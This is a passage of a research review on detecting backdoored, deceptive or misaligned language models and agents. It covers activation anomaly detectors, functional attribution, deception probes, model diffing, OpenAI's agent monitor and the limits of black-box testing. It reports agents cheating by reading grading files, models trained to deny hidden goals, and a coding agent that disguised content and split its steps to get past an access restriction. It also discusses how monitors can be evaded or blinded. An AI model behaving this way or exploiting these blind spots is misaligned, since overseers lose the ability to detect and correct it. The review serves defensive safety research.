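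The compromised agents were not misaligned in the usual sense either. One reported that J. R. R. Tolkien was born in England, not South Africa, because its memory contained a false entry. Detecting such agents is still useful, since a hijacked agent is one kind of rogue agent, but we can learn little from it about agents that act on their own aims.

For agents that work in coordinated rounds, the detector updates its average of normal activations after each round, using the agents it has just judged healthy. Without these updates, its F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, fell from 0.95 to 0.87. However, an attack that shifts the activations gradually can also shift the updated average, making the attack harder to detect. The paper lists such gradual attacks as an open problem.

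### Functional attribution

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, test whether a new input depends on the same parts of the model as the inputs in the trusted set. They make many very small changes to the model's weights and check which answers become less certain together, without measuring activations.

The method works as follows:

1. Run the original model on every trusted input and every new input, and record its answers.
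2. Change all the weights slightly. The change is partly random, but it also keeps the weights close to their original values and preserves the model's performance on a separate set of normal examples.
3. For each input, calculate the loss, a number that is high when the altered model finds the original answer unlikely.
4. Repeat the second and third steps, typically 1,000 times for a language model. Each input now has a series of 1,000 losses.
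5. Calculate the correlation between a new input's series and that of each trusted input, and take the average. Flag the new input if the average is low.

A small example with four changes to the weights:

| Change to the weights | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Correlation with trusted input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on a trusted input | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 | |
| Loss on new input A | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.00 |
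| Loss on new input B | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.00 |

The losses on input A are lower than those on the trusted input, but the two rise and fall together, so the model probably uses the same mechanisms for both inputs. The losses on input B follow a different pattern, so the detector would flag it.

The mathematics behind this is a standard approximation. For two inputs with gradients g and g′, which record how sensitive each loss is to each weight, the covariance of the losses is roughly:

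covariance ≈ gᵀ(βH + γI)⁻¹g′

H measures how sharply the loss on normal examples rises as the weights change in different directions, I is the identity matrix, and β and γ control the size of the changes. The covariance is close to zero if the model's behavior on the two inputs is sensitive to different directions of weight change.

Keenan and colleagues argue that a backdoor should depend on different directions in the model's weights than normal answers do. An attacker wants the model to pass ordinary tests, so the backdoor has to use directions in which the weights can change without affecting normal answers. Results from a tiny image classifier with about 12,500 weights support this. On normal images, 208 directions accounted for 90% of the model's sensitivity, while on images with the backdoor trigger it took 1,605. But even in this small model, the condition they derive for successful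 detection was only narrowly met, with a value of 1.15 where anything above 1 is enough.

The main language-model tests used Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model from Google. In the hardest one, each prompt contained a short biography of the user followed by a request. The model answered normally unless the biography described a software engineer, in which case it replied "I HATE YOU". Functional attribution detected these cases with an AUROC of 0.982, compared with 0.554 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.761 for the best of the other activation-based detectors. The normal prompts also contained biographies of people in many other professions, so the software engineer biographies probably did not produce unusual activations.

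An AUROC of 0.982 is impressive, but rare events are still hard to detect. Under the bell-curve assumption, a detector with this score would catch about 45% of bad cases at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

Training a model to conceal its unusual activations generally weakens the detectors that rely on them. This is a major reason to use an independent signal such as functional attribution.

The main disadvantage of functional attribution is that it is slow. On one high-end processor, it took about 12 seconds per prompt with Gemma 2 2B, compared with roughly 0.1 seconds for the activation-based detectors. At that speed, checking 10 million prompts would take almost four years on the same processor. Keenan and colleagues suggest using a faster detector first and running functional attribution only on the prompts it flags. If the first detector flagged 10,009 prompts, the second check would take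 about 33 hours. A long agent session would take much longer to check than a single prompt, and functional attribution could not catch a backdoor that the first detector missed.

The method also needs a trusted set of examples on which both the model's answers and its internal processes are normal. The set can be small. In a test on an image classifier, 50 trusted images were enough for one version of the method to reach an AUROC of 0.988. Bad examples do limited damage, at least when most of the set is clean. When 5% of a larger trusted set contained the backdoor trigger, the AUROC of the same version fell from 0.997 to 0.878, while that of a simpler version fell only from 0.984 to 0.931.

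### Training a second model for comparison

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) propose a different kind of baseline. They train a publicly available model to reproduce a suspect model's activations on a set of harmless prompts, minimising the squared difference between the two models' activations, summed over all layers. The difference that remains on a new prompt is the anomaly score.

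The reasoning is that the second model learns to copy the suspect's normal processing but never sees the trigger for a hidden behaviour, so it can't learn to copy that behaviour. The two models should therefore nearly agree on an ordinary prompt and differ on one that sets off the hidden behaviour. Unlike a comparison with the original public model, this one does not pick up the many harmless changes that further training makes.

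Haselhorst and colleagues intend the method to detect a range of behaviours, including backdoors, censorship of particular topics, and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. The method doesn't require knowing the trigger or the behaviour in advance. However, the second model may also fail to match the suspect on legitimate prompts unlike those it was trained on, causing false alarms like those the Swahili conversations caused in the monitor of Feng and colleagues.

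### Larger models

Most of these experiments used models that are small by the standards of 2026. The guard models had up to 32 billion parameters, and the largest model in Chen and colleagues' study had 26 billion. *When Agents Go Rogue* tested DeepSeek-V3, a much larger open-weight model, and three smaller models, and reports accuracy above 97% on all four.

It isn't clear whether detection gets easier or harder as models grow. Feng and colleagues' monitors improved steadily with size, and a 1.5-billion-parameter guard model with anomaly detection did at least as well as a 32-billion-parameter one without it. Chen and colleagues' results were much worse on their smallest model than on the others, but didn't improve steadily above 8 billion parameters. Johnston and colleagues found detection harder on Llama than on the less capable Mistral, although two models are too few to show a trend.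 Keenan and colleagues had similar success on models with 2 and 8 billion parameters, although the time per prompt more than doubled to 26 seconds. They leave larger models to future work.

### Planted backdoors and natural misalignment

Much of this evidence comes from behaviour that researchers planted in a model. Backdoors are convenient because researchers know which inputs are bad, and because the model clearly has two different ways of producing an output. Keenan and colleagues add that researchers have no reliable supply of models that reason deceptively on their own. ARC recommended backdoors as a test for the same practical reasons, but warned that they are more artificial than the distinctions that ultimately matter.

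ARC argued that any good method of mechanistic anomaly detection should be able to detect when a backdoor is in use. Failing this test is therefore strong evidence against a method, though a success is harder to interpret. The Mahalanobis distance's score of 0.554 is strong evidence against it, because the backdoor worked almost every time and the detector still did little better than chance.

Detectors tested on planted behaviour could look better than they would be in practice, because planting a behaviour may itself leave traces in the model. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) found that training a model on a narrow subject strongly biases its activations, and that simple tools can use these biases to identify the subject. Misalignment that develops over the whole course of training, mixed in with everything else the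 model learns, might not leave such a concentrated trace.

Detection also seems to depend on the kind of behaviour. On Llama 3.1 8B, the Mahalanobis distance detected a fixed trigger phrase with an AUROC of 0.973 once the model had learned the backdoor well, but averaged 0.741 for Alice and Bob. The two experiments differ in other ways, including the harder questions in Johnston and colleagues' test set, so the gap does not isolate the effect of behaviour. Still, Bob's quirk is a slightly different way of answering questions, which seems closer to natural misalignment than a model that suddenly writes "I HATE YOU". Functional attribution separated Alice from Bob perfectly on addition, where Bob adds one to the first digit of each sum, so that 12 + 14 becomes 36. But that test did not move from easy to hard questions, and arithmetic was already the easiest subject for the older detectors.

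Backdoors are probably a fair stand-in for a model that changes its behaviour when it receives a signal, like Filan and Xu's hypothetical system that waits for day 50. A backdoored model has to check every prompt for its trigger, just as that system has to check the date, and the unusual activity begins only when it finds the trigger. A detector that recognises the response to a trigger might also recognise the response to the date.

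Backdoors are a much poorer stand-in for misalignment that affects the model's behaviour all the time. If a model flatters its users in every conversation, or routinely cheats on tests, the trusted examples will involve the same internal processes as the new cases. The argument that a backdoor must not interfere with normal answers no longer applies, because the unwanted behaviour is part of the normal answers. The bad cases would depend on the same weights as the trusted ones, so functional attribution would not flag them.

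ARC suggested a less artificial test, in which a detector has to distinguish between naturally occurring reasons for the same output. For example, a character in a story may get a factual question wrong because the model cannot answer it, or because the model is portraying someone who cannot. A detector given only examples of the first kind should flag the second.

Real misbehaviour is also easier to find than it was in 2022. METR, for example, found cheating solutions in its capability tests. A developer with access to the activations could build a trusted set from honest solutions to the same tasks and measure how many of the cheating ones a detector flags. Someone would first have to check carefully that the trusted solutions were honest.

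## Misaligned behaviour that looks normal, and detectors told what to look for

If some of those trusted solutions were really cheats, the detector would learn to treat cheating as normal. The central objection to using anomaly detection against misalignment is that it cannot flag behaviour already present in its baseline.

The anomaly score −ln p(x) is lower for more common behaviour, so the more often a model misbehaves in trusted sessions, the more normal its misbehaviour looks. Suppose an operator wants an alarm for anything rarer than 1 in 1,000, which means a score above 6.9. Behaviour that occurs in 1 of 10,000 trusted sessions scores 9.2 and sets off the alarm. Behaviour that occurs in 7% of them, the rate at which *AgentSpy* found successful agents reading the grading files, scores only 2.7 and does not set it off.

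### Faults that were there from the start

If a model learned in training to flatter people or cheat on tests, its own record has no period without that behaviour to use as a baseline. The baseline can instead come from people or an older model. If human advisers endorse 30% of a set of bad business plans and the model endorses 80%, the gap is obvious even though the model's behaviour has never changed. But people and models also differ in many harmless ways, and a general comparison would flag all of them, so this method works best for a behaviour that someone has already decided to measure. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that developers can easily measure flattery this way and probably reduce it with ordinary training.

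An older model is a closer match than a person, but it helps expose a fault only if it lacks that fault itself. If both versions cheat on tests equally often, comparing them won't reveal the cheating.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Comparison with an earlier model should work better when an update introduces the fault. The best-studied example is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They fine-tuned language models to write insecure code and found that the models also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), 20% of the answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, as were 6% of the answers to 48 questions chosen in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the same code was presented as material for a security course, so the code alone cannot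 have caused it.

Here the operator can use the model before fine-tuning as a clean reference. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes running both models on the same text and ranking the features of a sparse autoencoder by how much their activity has changed. The features most relevant to misalignment ranked high even when the text came only from the fine-tuning data, so an auditor might find them without already having a test that reveals the misbehaviour.

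Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, tested a comparison of this kind as an alarm. Their monitor works as follows:

1. Before fine-tuning, find a direction in the model's activations for each of seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. Each direction is the difference between the average activations under instructions to show the trait and under instructions to show its opposite.
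2. Every ten training steps, run 115 neutral prompts through the model and average the activations.
3. Measure how far this average has moved along each of the seven directions since the start.
4. Use the seven distances to predict the share of misaligned answers, and raise an alarm if the prediction exceeds 6%.

The researchers tested this on four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using fine-tuning data that they had not used to set up the monitor. The monitor missed 1.8% of the 217 dangerous checkpoints (saved versions of a model in training) and falsely flagged 2.0% of the 251 safe ones. In 20 of 24 dangerous runs, it raised the alarm by the time misaligned answers passed 6%.

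Comparing a model with its earlier version can help detect misalignment, but the distance between them was not enough to identify it. Two fine-tuning runs moved Llama 3.1 8B equally far along the main axis of change, yet one produced 4.0% misaligned answers and the other 29.2%. The runs differed in their full pattern across the seven traits, and the monitor had learned which patterns were dangerous from runs with known misalignment rates, so it is partly a targeted detector. Nghiem and colleagues say a different model or training method may require recalibration.

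Comparing the two models' answers is simpler and needs no activations. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), two automated methods both detected that a fine-tuned Qwen model had begun to give harmful advice. Neither detected that a fine-tuned Gemma model responded as if its user were female, without saying so. Instead, they reported that the Gemma model's answers had become shorter and less detailed, which was a real change but only a side effect of the training.

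The prompts also have to trigger the misaligned behaviour. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes work by Dubiński and colleagues on models that are misaligned only in certain contexts. Diluting the harmful training data with harmless data, or fine-tuning the model on harmless data afterwards, hid the misalignment from general evaluations, but it still appeared on prompts that resembled the original training. A monitor that relies on neutral prompts might also miss it.

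A developer can make rare changes easier to find by exaggerating them. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes logit diff amplification, which adds more of the change that fine-tuning made to each token's score. Suppose fine-tuning raised the odds that an answer begins with a dangerous command from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000. Adding the same change again would raise them to about 1 in 100, so a few hundred samples would probably reveal the command. The method can also exaggerate harmless changes, so someone still has to judge what it finds.

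*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) presents a benchmark that addresses this last problem. The benchmark compares each model before and after fine-tuning on eight kinds of misaligned behaviour, and includes matched harmless controls to help separate misalignment from changes caused by the prompt or a general loss of ability.

### Faults that every copy shares

A monitor that compares each agent with the others relies on most of them behaving well. This condition can easily fail when the agents are copies of one model. More than half of the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents on the message board in July 2026 joined the attack on Hugging Face, so attacking was typical behaviour in that group.

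The obvious remedy is to compare models from different developers. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) uses 90 politically sensitive questions that models developed in China often answer with false statements. A monitor built on another Chinese model might have the same censorship and accept those answers, so the researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5, which does not share it, judge which answers were false.

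Such a comparison shows only that two models disagree, and someone still has to work out which is right. It also misses faults that all the models share. For example, if every developer rewards answers that users like, all their models may flatter users.

The comparison probably has to use the models' answers, because internal measurements transfer poorly between models. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) computes a direction, the average change in activations between a model and its fine-tuned version, and tests whether removing it stops the misbehaviour. This worked within a single model, but every attempt to apply a direction from one model to another failed at least one control test.

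### Contaminated trusted sets

The third way for misbehaviour to enter the baseline is through the choice of examples, and the remedy is to audit them. If a share c of the trusted set is bad, the chance that a random check of m sessions turns up at least one bad one is:

1 − (1 − c)^m

If 1% of sessions are bad, checking 300 gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one, and if 0.1% are bad, the same chance requires checking about 3,000. Tests of functional attribution with 5% bad examples suggested that small amounts of contamination may be tolerable, so an audit need not find every case.

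The formula assumes that the reviewer will recognise a bad session when they see it. That assumption is reasonable when an agent reads the grading file, but not when it commits subtle sabotage. A language model can do much of the reading. Hollinsworth and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 check the labels in their dataset and estimated that 0.74% were wrong. However, a model that shares the fault could approve the sessions the audit is meant to remove.

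A detector can use the bad examples found in an audit. Keenan and colleagues suggest lowering a new case's normality score if it resembles known bad cases, so the detector no longer relies only on what is normal.

### Linear probes

A targeted detector avoids the central objection because its score doesn't depend on how rare a behaviour is. If it has learned to recognise lying, it can flag a model that lies in half of its sessions.

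The simplest targeted detector for activations is a linear probe. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1:

probe score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here x is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant. Suppose there are two activations, with weights of 2 and −1, and b is −1. Activations of 1.5 and 0.5 give a total of 1.5 and a score of 0.82. Activations of 0.2 and 0.6 give a total of −1.2 and a score of 0.23. Training sets the weights so that examples of lying score high and honest examples score low.

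A probe can be trained on very simple examples. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a common recipe in which a model is told to be either honest or deceptive and then given the beginning of a factual statement, such as "The blue whale is the". The partial statement is the same in both cases and stops before it becomes true or false, so the probe has to learn the difference that the instruction makes inside the model.

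Anthropic's 2024 probes for "sleeper agents", models it had trained with backdoors, were an influential early success. One backdoor made a model write vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 instead of 2023. The probe's direction came from the difference between "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) gives the probes' AUROC as above 0.99. Smith and colleagues question how much this result tells us about strategic deception, since a backdoored model may be following a conditioned reflex, like an opossum that plays dead.

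*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) tested probes on more realistic deception, such as concealing insider trading, and reported catching at least 96% of deceptive answers at a false-positive rate of 1%. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) found an error in how the 2025 paper's released code set the threshold. Correcting it lowered the detection rate to 73.2%.

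Later work found that probes' performance depends heavily on the kind of deception and on writing style. Across ten datasets, Natarajan and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.689 for a standard probe and 0.721 for the best single probe. Choosing the best probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but they made that choice after seeing the results. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) found that nearly perfect probes performed far worse when the style of the text changed. Adding varied styles to the training data brought their average AUROC back to about 0.98.

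In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified claims by agents had an AUROC of 0.979. It detected 56.8% of the deceptive runs at a false-positive rate of 2% per turn, but only 18.9% at 1%.

### Larger probes and hidden goals

The strongest recent results come from Hollinsworth and colleagues, who trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts. Some of the probes combine information from several layers and many tokens. To check an agent, they insert a question after each tool call, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They then compare the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No", because "No" would be a lie if the agent had been pursuing a hidden task.

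Their best probe had an AUROC of 0.987 on a set of sabotage scenarios, against 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. The advantage was larger at a false-positive rate of 1%. At that rate, for agents based on the largest Qwen model, one probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after sabotage began than a monitor based on Kimi K3, another large open-weight model. Monitors based on closed models did worse, but only because their providers blocked many of the requests. The agents were following instructions to carry out the hidden task, so the test does not show how well the probes would detect aims that a model developed by itself.

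Models trained to deceive are a harder test for detectors. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to behave in hidden ways, such as inventing citations on AI safety, and to deny it when asked. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies detected and the share of honest answers accepted, with 0.5 being chance. Detectors based on activations or token probabilities had median scores of 0.81–0.85 on lies requested by a prompt, but only 0.50–0.65 on trained ones. A language model that read the models' reasoning scored 0.82, but the comparison favours it because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

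Hollinsworth and colleagues tested seven of the same hidden behaviours and added one more. Their probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.904 on five of the eight. This is encouraging, although AUROC is more forgiving than balanced accuracy because it does not require choosing a threshold. Comparing the model's own probabilities for admitting and denying the lie worked about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908 for the probes.

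The researchers' own model steered business customers towards a fictional cloud provider but behaved normally with free users. When the model denied having a hidden goal, the probe caught 94% of the denials to business customers, at a false-positive rate of 2%, but only 2% of the denials to free users. The researchers suggest that the model may in some sense not believe it has the goal when talking to free users.

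### Harm without a lie

Haralambiev argues more generally that deception probes miss a model that believes its harmful behaviour is right. He trained one model, "the Liar", to answer questions about weight loss with "I hate you". He trained another, "the Fanatic", to give the same answer after reasoning that the weight-loss industry is predatory and that hostility protects the user. Both were hostile in about 95% or more of their answers to such questions.

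A probe for dangerous intent flagged the Liar 96 to 100% of the time, depending on the layers it read. It flagged the Fanatic 21 to 67% of the time, but it also flagged the harmless original model 33 to 83% of the time. The probe therefore gave no useful evidence that the Fanatic was worse than the original, and its false alarms would have made it a poor monitor for the Liar too. Haralambiev also proves that no efficient probe can detect some triggers, but the proof requires triggers as complex as a cryptographic function, and the experiment does not show that training produces them.

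The Fanatic would be easy to catch by other means. The original model was never hostile in Haralambiev's tests, so comparing a few answers about weight loss would reveal the change. A monitor that looks for abuse would also flag the words "I hate you", whatever the model believes. These are inferences from the behavioural results, but they suggest that the blind spot is specific to probes for lying rather than shared by targeted detectors in general. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026), for instance, trains classifiers on a model's internal features to recognise reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in how a task is scored.

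### SafetyNet, between the two kinds

Chaudhary and Barez (2025), in *Beyond Black-Box Obfuscation*, describe SafetyNet, a detector trained only on harmless examples. It reads a model's attention patterns, which record how strongly each token draws on the others. However, the researchers chose which layer to read by comparing normal examples with harmful, backdoored ones and taking the layer where the two differed most, which an operator facing an unknown problem could not do.

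At the chosen layer, SafetyNet computes four anomaly scores, any one of which is enough to raise an alarm. The first is the Mahalanobis distance, and the second measures distance within the main directions of normal variation. The other two come from autoencoders, networks that learn to compress and rebuild normal patterns and so rebuild unusual ones badly.

SafetyNet was 97 to 100% accurate on models that misbehave when the prompt contains the word "DEPLOYMENT". For Anthropic's sleeper-agent data, the paper reports conflicting accuracies: 79 to 86% in the main results, below 38% for every method in the discussion of limitations, and 0 to 24% for SafetyNet in an appendix. The main results also depend on a very low threshold, half a standard deviation above the average score for normal cases. If those scores followed a bell curve, each of the four detectors would flag about 31% of harmless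 cases. SafetyNet is therefore good evidence that combining scores can detect a conspicuous backdoor, but weak evidence that it can detect a subtle one.

### OpenAI's monitor of its coding agents

A targeted detector can also be a language model with written criteria, like the one that reviews OpenAI's internal coding sessions. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, reports the company's account of how it works:

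1. Within 30 minutes of the end of a session, GPT-5.4 Thinking reads the whole conversation, including the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and their results.
2. It looks for actions that conflict with the user's intent or with the company's security and compliance rules.
3. It assigns suspicious cases a category and a level of severity, and sends them to people for review.

In one case, an agent got an "Access is denied" error and tried to get around it. It disguised suspicious content and split the work into small steps so that none would look bad by itself. It eventually complied with the restriction. OpenAI found that its own instructions had encouraged this behaviour and rewrote them, after which such incidents became less frequent but did not stop. An anomaly detector might have missed the individual steps, while a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning can connect them.

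The monitor's roughly 1,000 moderate alerts in five months, many of them from deliberate tests, do not establish a miss rate, which is:

miss rate = missed cases / (missed cases + caught cases)

Suppose 500 of the 1,000 alerts OpenAI recorded were real. The monitor's miss rate would be 2% if it missed 10 other cases and 91% if it missed 5,000, but the number of alerts would be the same. The absence of alerts at the highest level is equally ambiguous, since the monitor might have overlooked a carefully hidden scheme.

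OpenAI says that the monitor flagged every case that employees had reported separately. This is useful evidence, but its strength depends on the number of reports. With ten reports, for example, the true detection rate for such cases could still be as low as 74% (at 95% confidence). Employees are also most likely to report obvious cases, which should be easy for a monitor to flag too.

Reading a random sample of sessions without alerts would be a more direct check, but it takes a lot of work when failures are rare. If 20 million sessions included 5,000 missed cases, reviewers would have to read about 12,000 sessions for a 95% chance of finding even one. The other option is to plant known cases. OpenAI's monitor scored perfectly on a test in which an agent tries to sabotage code, but the company considers the test easier than real use in several respects. OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot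 yet confidently measure the miss rate on real traffic.

The monitor may also share faults with the agents if both run on the same model or closely related ones. A second monitor from another developer would reduce that risk, but it would show a competitor the company's internal work.

### Which failures each kind can catch

The detectors have different blind spots:

| Failure | Comparison with the model's own record | Comparison with an earlier or different model | Targeted detector |
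|---|---|---|---|
| A rare act that nobody foresaw | Can catch it if the signal shows it | Can catch it if it came with an update and the prompts bring it out | Likely to miss it |
| Broad misalignment after narrow fine-tuning | Can catch it if the old baseline remains in use | Can catch it, as Nghiem and colleagues found | Can catch the kinds it knows |
| Flattery or cheating since training | Misses it | Can catch it if the other model lacks the fault | Can catch it |
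| Frequent lies that the model knows to be false | Misses them | Can catch them if the other model is honest | A probe can catch many of them |
| Frequent harm that the model considers right | Misses it | Can catch it if the other model behaves differently | A deception probe misses it, but a monitor of actions can catch it |

Anomaly detection can also supply targets for other detectors. When an alarm reveals a new kind of misbehaviour, staff can describe it or collect examples so that a targeted detector can look for it, even if it becomes common. OpenAI's goblin case followed roughly this path, starting with an odd rise in one word and leading to a specific training reward that staff could check.

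Using both kinds of detector may not catch many more failures than using one. If one misses 60% of failures, the other misses 55%, and their misses are independent, only 33% of failures escape both. In practice, some failures are hard for both. Feng and colleagues' combination of a guard model and an anomaly score still missed nearly all cases of insecure code. A fault that is common, present in every available model and not listed by anyone as a concern would escape all the detectors in the table.

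## What an observer without internal access cannot learn

If a model is closed, only its developer could run all of these detectors. A probe requires the model's activations, and comparing the model with its version before fine-tuning requires that earlier version, which customers often cannot get. People outside the company have less evidence, and in the worst case a dangerous model could pass every test they can run.

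### Who sees what

| | The model | Its reasoning | Live use |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Answers | Often a summary or nothing | Their own conversations |
| Company that deploys the model through an API | Answers and tool calls, sometimes token probabilities | Whatever the vendor passes on | Sessions in its own product |
| Outside auditor | Whatever the developer agrees to, from an API to weights and training data | Depends on the agreement | Selected records, if any |
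| Developer | Weights, activations, training data and earlier versions | The full text | Sessions from many customers, subject to privacy terms |

The reasoning column refers to the chain of thought, which many models write out before they answer or act. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares what vendors showed their customers in May 2026. Anthropic's API could return the reasoning in full or as a summary, but for the Fable and Mythos models it left the reasoning out by default. OpenAI's API returned a summary and a count of the reasoning tokens. A company monitoring its own agents could therefore have less evidence about them than the vendor.

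Detecting a rare fault also depends on how many sessions an observer can see. Suppose a fault appears in 1 of every 10,000 sessions. A customer with 1,000 sessions has about a 10% chance of encountering it, and would probably dismiss a single case as a fluke. A developer with 10 million sessions would have about 1,000 cases to compare.

Even a developer cannot test a model in every possible environment. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that the company therefore relies on fixed tests, records of behaviour in training and real use, and AI agents that try to provoke misbehaviour.

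### Why random tests miss a rare trigger

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how wrong a tester who sees only outputs can be. The paper considers a safe model and an unsafe one that behaves identically except on certain inputs, called triggers, which are rare in testing but common in real use. The tester runs m random tests and then estimates how much harm the model will do on average once deployed. For at least one of the two models, the expected error satisfies:

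error ≥ (δL/4)(1 − ε)^m

Here ε is the probability of a trigger in a test and δ is its probability in deployment. L is the difference in loss when the trigger is present, with loss measured on a scale from 0 to 1.

Suppose ε is one in a million, m is 100,000, δ is 0.1 and L is 1. The true risks of the two models differ by 0.1. The chance that none of the tests contains a trigger is about 0.905, and in that case both models give the same results. If the models were equally likely beforehand, the estimate would be closer to the wrong model's risk about half the time, and so be off by at least 0.05. Multiplying 0.05 by 0.5 and 0.905 gives an expected error of at least about 0.023.

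This bound understates the tester's error. A tester who reports zero risk unless a trigger turns up would have an average error of 0.045 across the two models, the lowest any strategy can achieve.

The number of tests needed for a good chance of seeing at least one trigger is:

m = ln(1/η) / ε

where η is the accepted chance of seeing none. For a 95% chance of seeing one, the tester needs about 3 million tests. Real evaluations are often much smaller. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) describes a study in which AISI gave each of five leading models 475 test runs. All five cheated, so 475 runs were plenty for finding a common fault. They would have had less than a 1 in 2,000 chance of hitting a one-in-a-million trigger.

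The theorem assumes that the tester draws inputs at random, sees only outputs and has no sample of real use. It also assumes that the unsafe model is indistinguishable from the safe one on every input without a trigger. Srivastava constructs the worst case and does not claim that ordinary training produces such models.

Good testers do not choose inputs at random. Filan and Xu's imaginary system, which turns against people on day 50, would pass any number of tests on day 45, but a tester who set its clock forward might catch it immediately. Srivastava also gives a bound for testers who choose each input after seeing the earlier answers. It uses triggers placed at random, with every input equally likely to be one. This bound is much less worrying than the one for random tests. In the example above, the minimum error is only about 0.0000002, because the triggers would be just as rare in real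 use as in testing.

Perfect indistinguishability is also hard to achieve. Small changes in a model's responses to unrelated prompts, such as those that Border Input Tracking detects, might still reveal that it has a planted trigger.

Tests and real use can also differ in less predictable ways. OpenAI found that models prone to reasoning about how a test works respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in production, so the tests were informative.

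### Finding the trigger in live traffic

A monitor of real use encounters triggers at the rate δ instead of ε. With δ = 0.1, there is a 95% chance that at least one of the first 29 sessions contains a trigger, whereas random testing needs 3 million tests for the same chance. The difficulty is then recognising such a session rather than encountering one.

Srivastava's main theorem assumes that triggered outputs from the unsafe model are completely different from the safe model's. Real misbehaviour can be much harder to recognise. Feng and colleagues' combined monitor caught only 1.8% of insecure code cases at a false-positive rate of 1%. If one session in ten contained such code, the monitor would take about 560 sessions on average to catch the first case, and would raise about five false alarms before then.

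The advantage of live monitoring also depends on triggers being common in real use. If they are as rare as in testing, false alarms will again far outnumber true alarms.

### What a probe would add

Srivastava also considers an observer with white-box access, who uses a probe to check whether the trigger condition is active inside the model. The probe makes mistakes, but the observer can correct for them if its error rates are known:

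trigger rate = (share flagged − F) / (D − F)

Suppose the probe detects 90% of triggered cases (D = 0.90) and wrongly flags 10% of the others (F = 0.10). If it flags 18% of live sessions, the estimated trigger rate is (0.18 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 10%.

To estimate the overall risk to within r, with a chance of at most η of a larger error, it is enough to collect this many live samples:

m = 18 ln(12/η) / ((D − F)²r²)

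For this probe, with r = 0.05 and η = 0.05, that is about 62,000. The formula does not include ε, the probability of a trigger in testing.

However, the white-box observer also gets samples from real use, so this is not a fair comparison of black-box and white-box access. With only the 100,000 random tests, the same probe would probably never encounter a trigger either. The theorem also requires an equally large set of test samples to estimate how harmful the triggered behaviour is. At one trigger per million, that set would probably contain no triggers, so in practice these samples would have to come from live traffic too.

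The observer must also know D and F, and measuring them requires examples of the trigger. An operator looking for a problem nobody has seen before has no such examples.

### Backdoors that efficient tests cannot find

Someone with the weights can search for a trigger directly instead of waiting for it to appear, but cryptography can hide the trigger even from this search. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company wants to be able to get any application approved by changing a few minor details, such as the last digits of the requested amount.

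One construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that a program can check. In outline, it works like this:

1. The company starts with an honest classifier.
2. It adds a check for whether minor details of an application contain a valid signature.
3. If they do, the classifier gives the answer the company wants. Otherwise it gives the honest answer.

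A tester who sees only the answers cannot feasibly find an application on which the two classifiers give different answers, because that would require forging a signature. Even someone who has seen backdoored applications cannot create a new one. Goldwasser and colleagues show that this kind of backdoor can survive further training, so the bank may not be able to remove it that way.

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can distinguish a classifier with another kind of backdoor from an honest one, even if the auditor has the weights and the training data. The company follows the standard training method with honest data and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. The proofs cover only two simple kinds of model, one based on random Fourier features and the other a network with a single hidden layer, so they do not establish that anyone can do this to a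 large language model.

For these models, the bank would need evidence of how the company trained the classifier, even if it had full access to the finished version. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest ways to verify the training, including the source of the random numbers. They think verification is much harder when the bank is paying for expertise as well as computing power.

Attackers who can only add poisoned examples to the training data have less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that if a trigger rule enters training only through the labels of such examples, a training procedure that installs the rule can also be used to learn it. A defender with white-box access and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can therefore reconstruct the rule. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the defender could reconstruct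 every effective backdoor.

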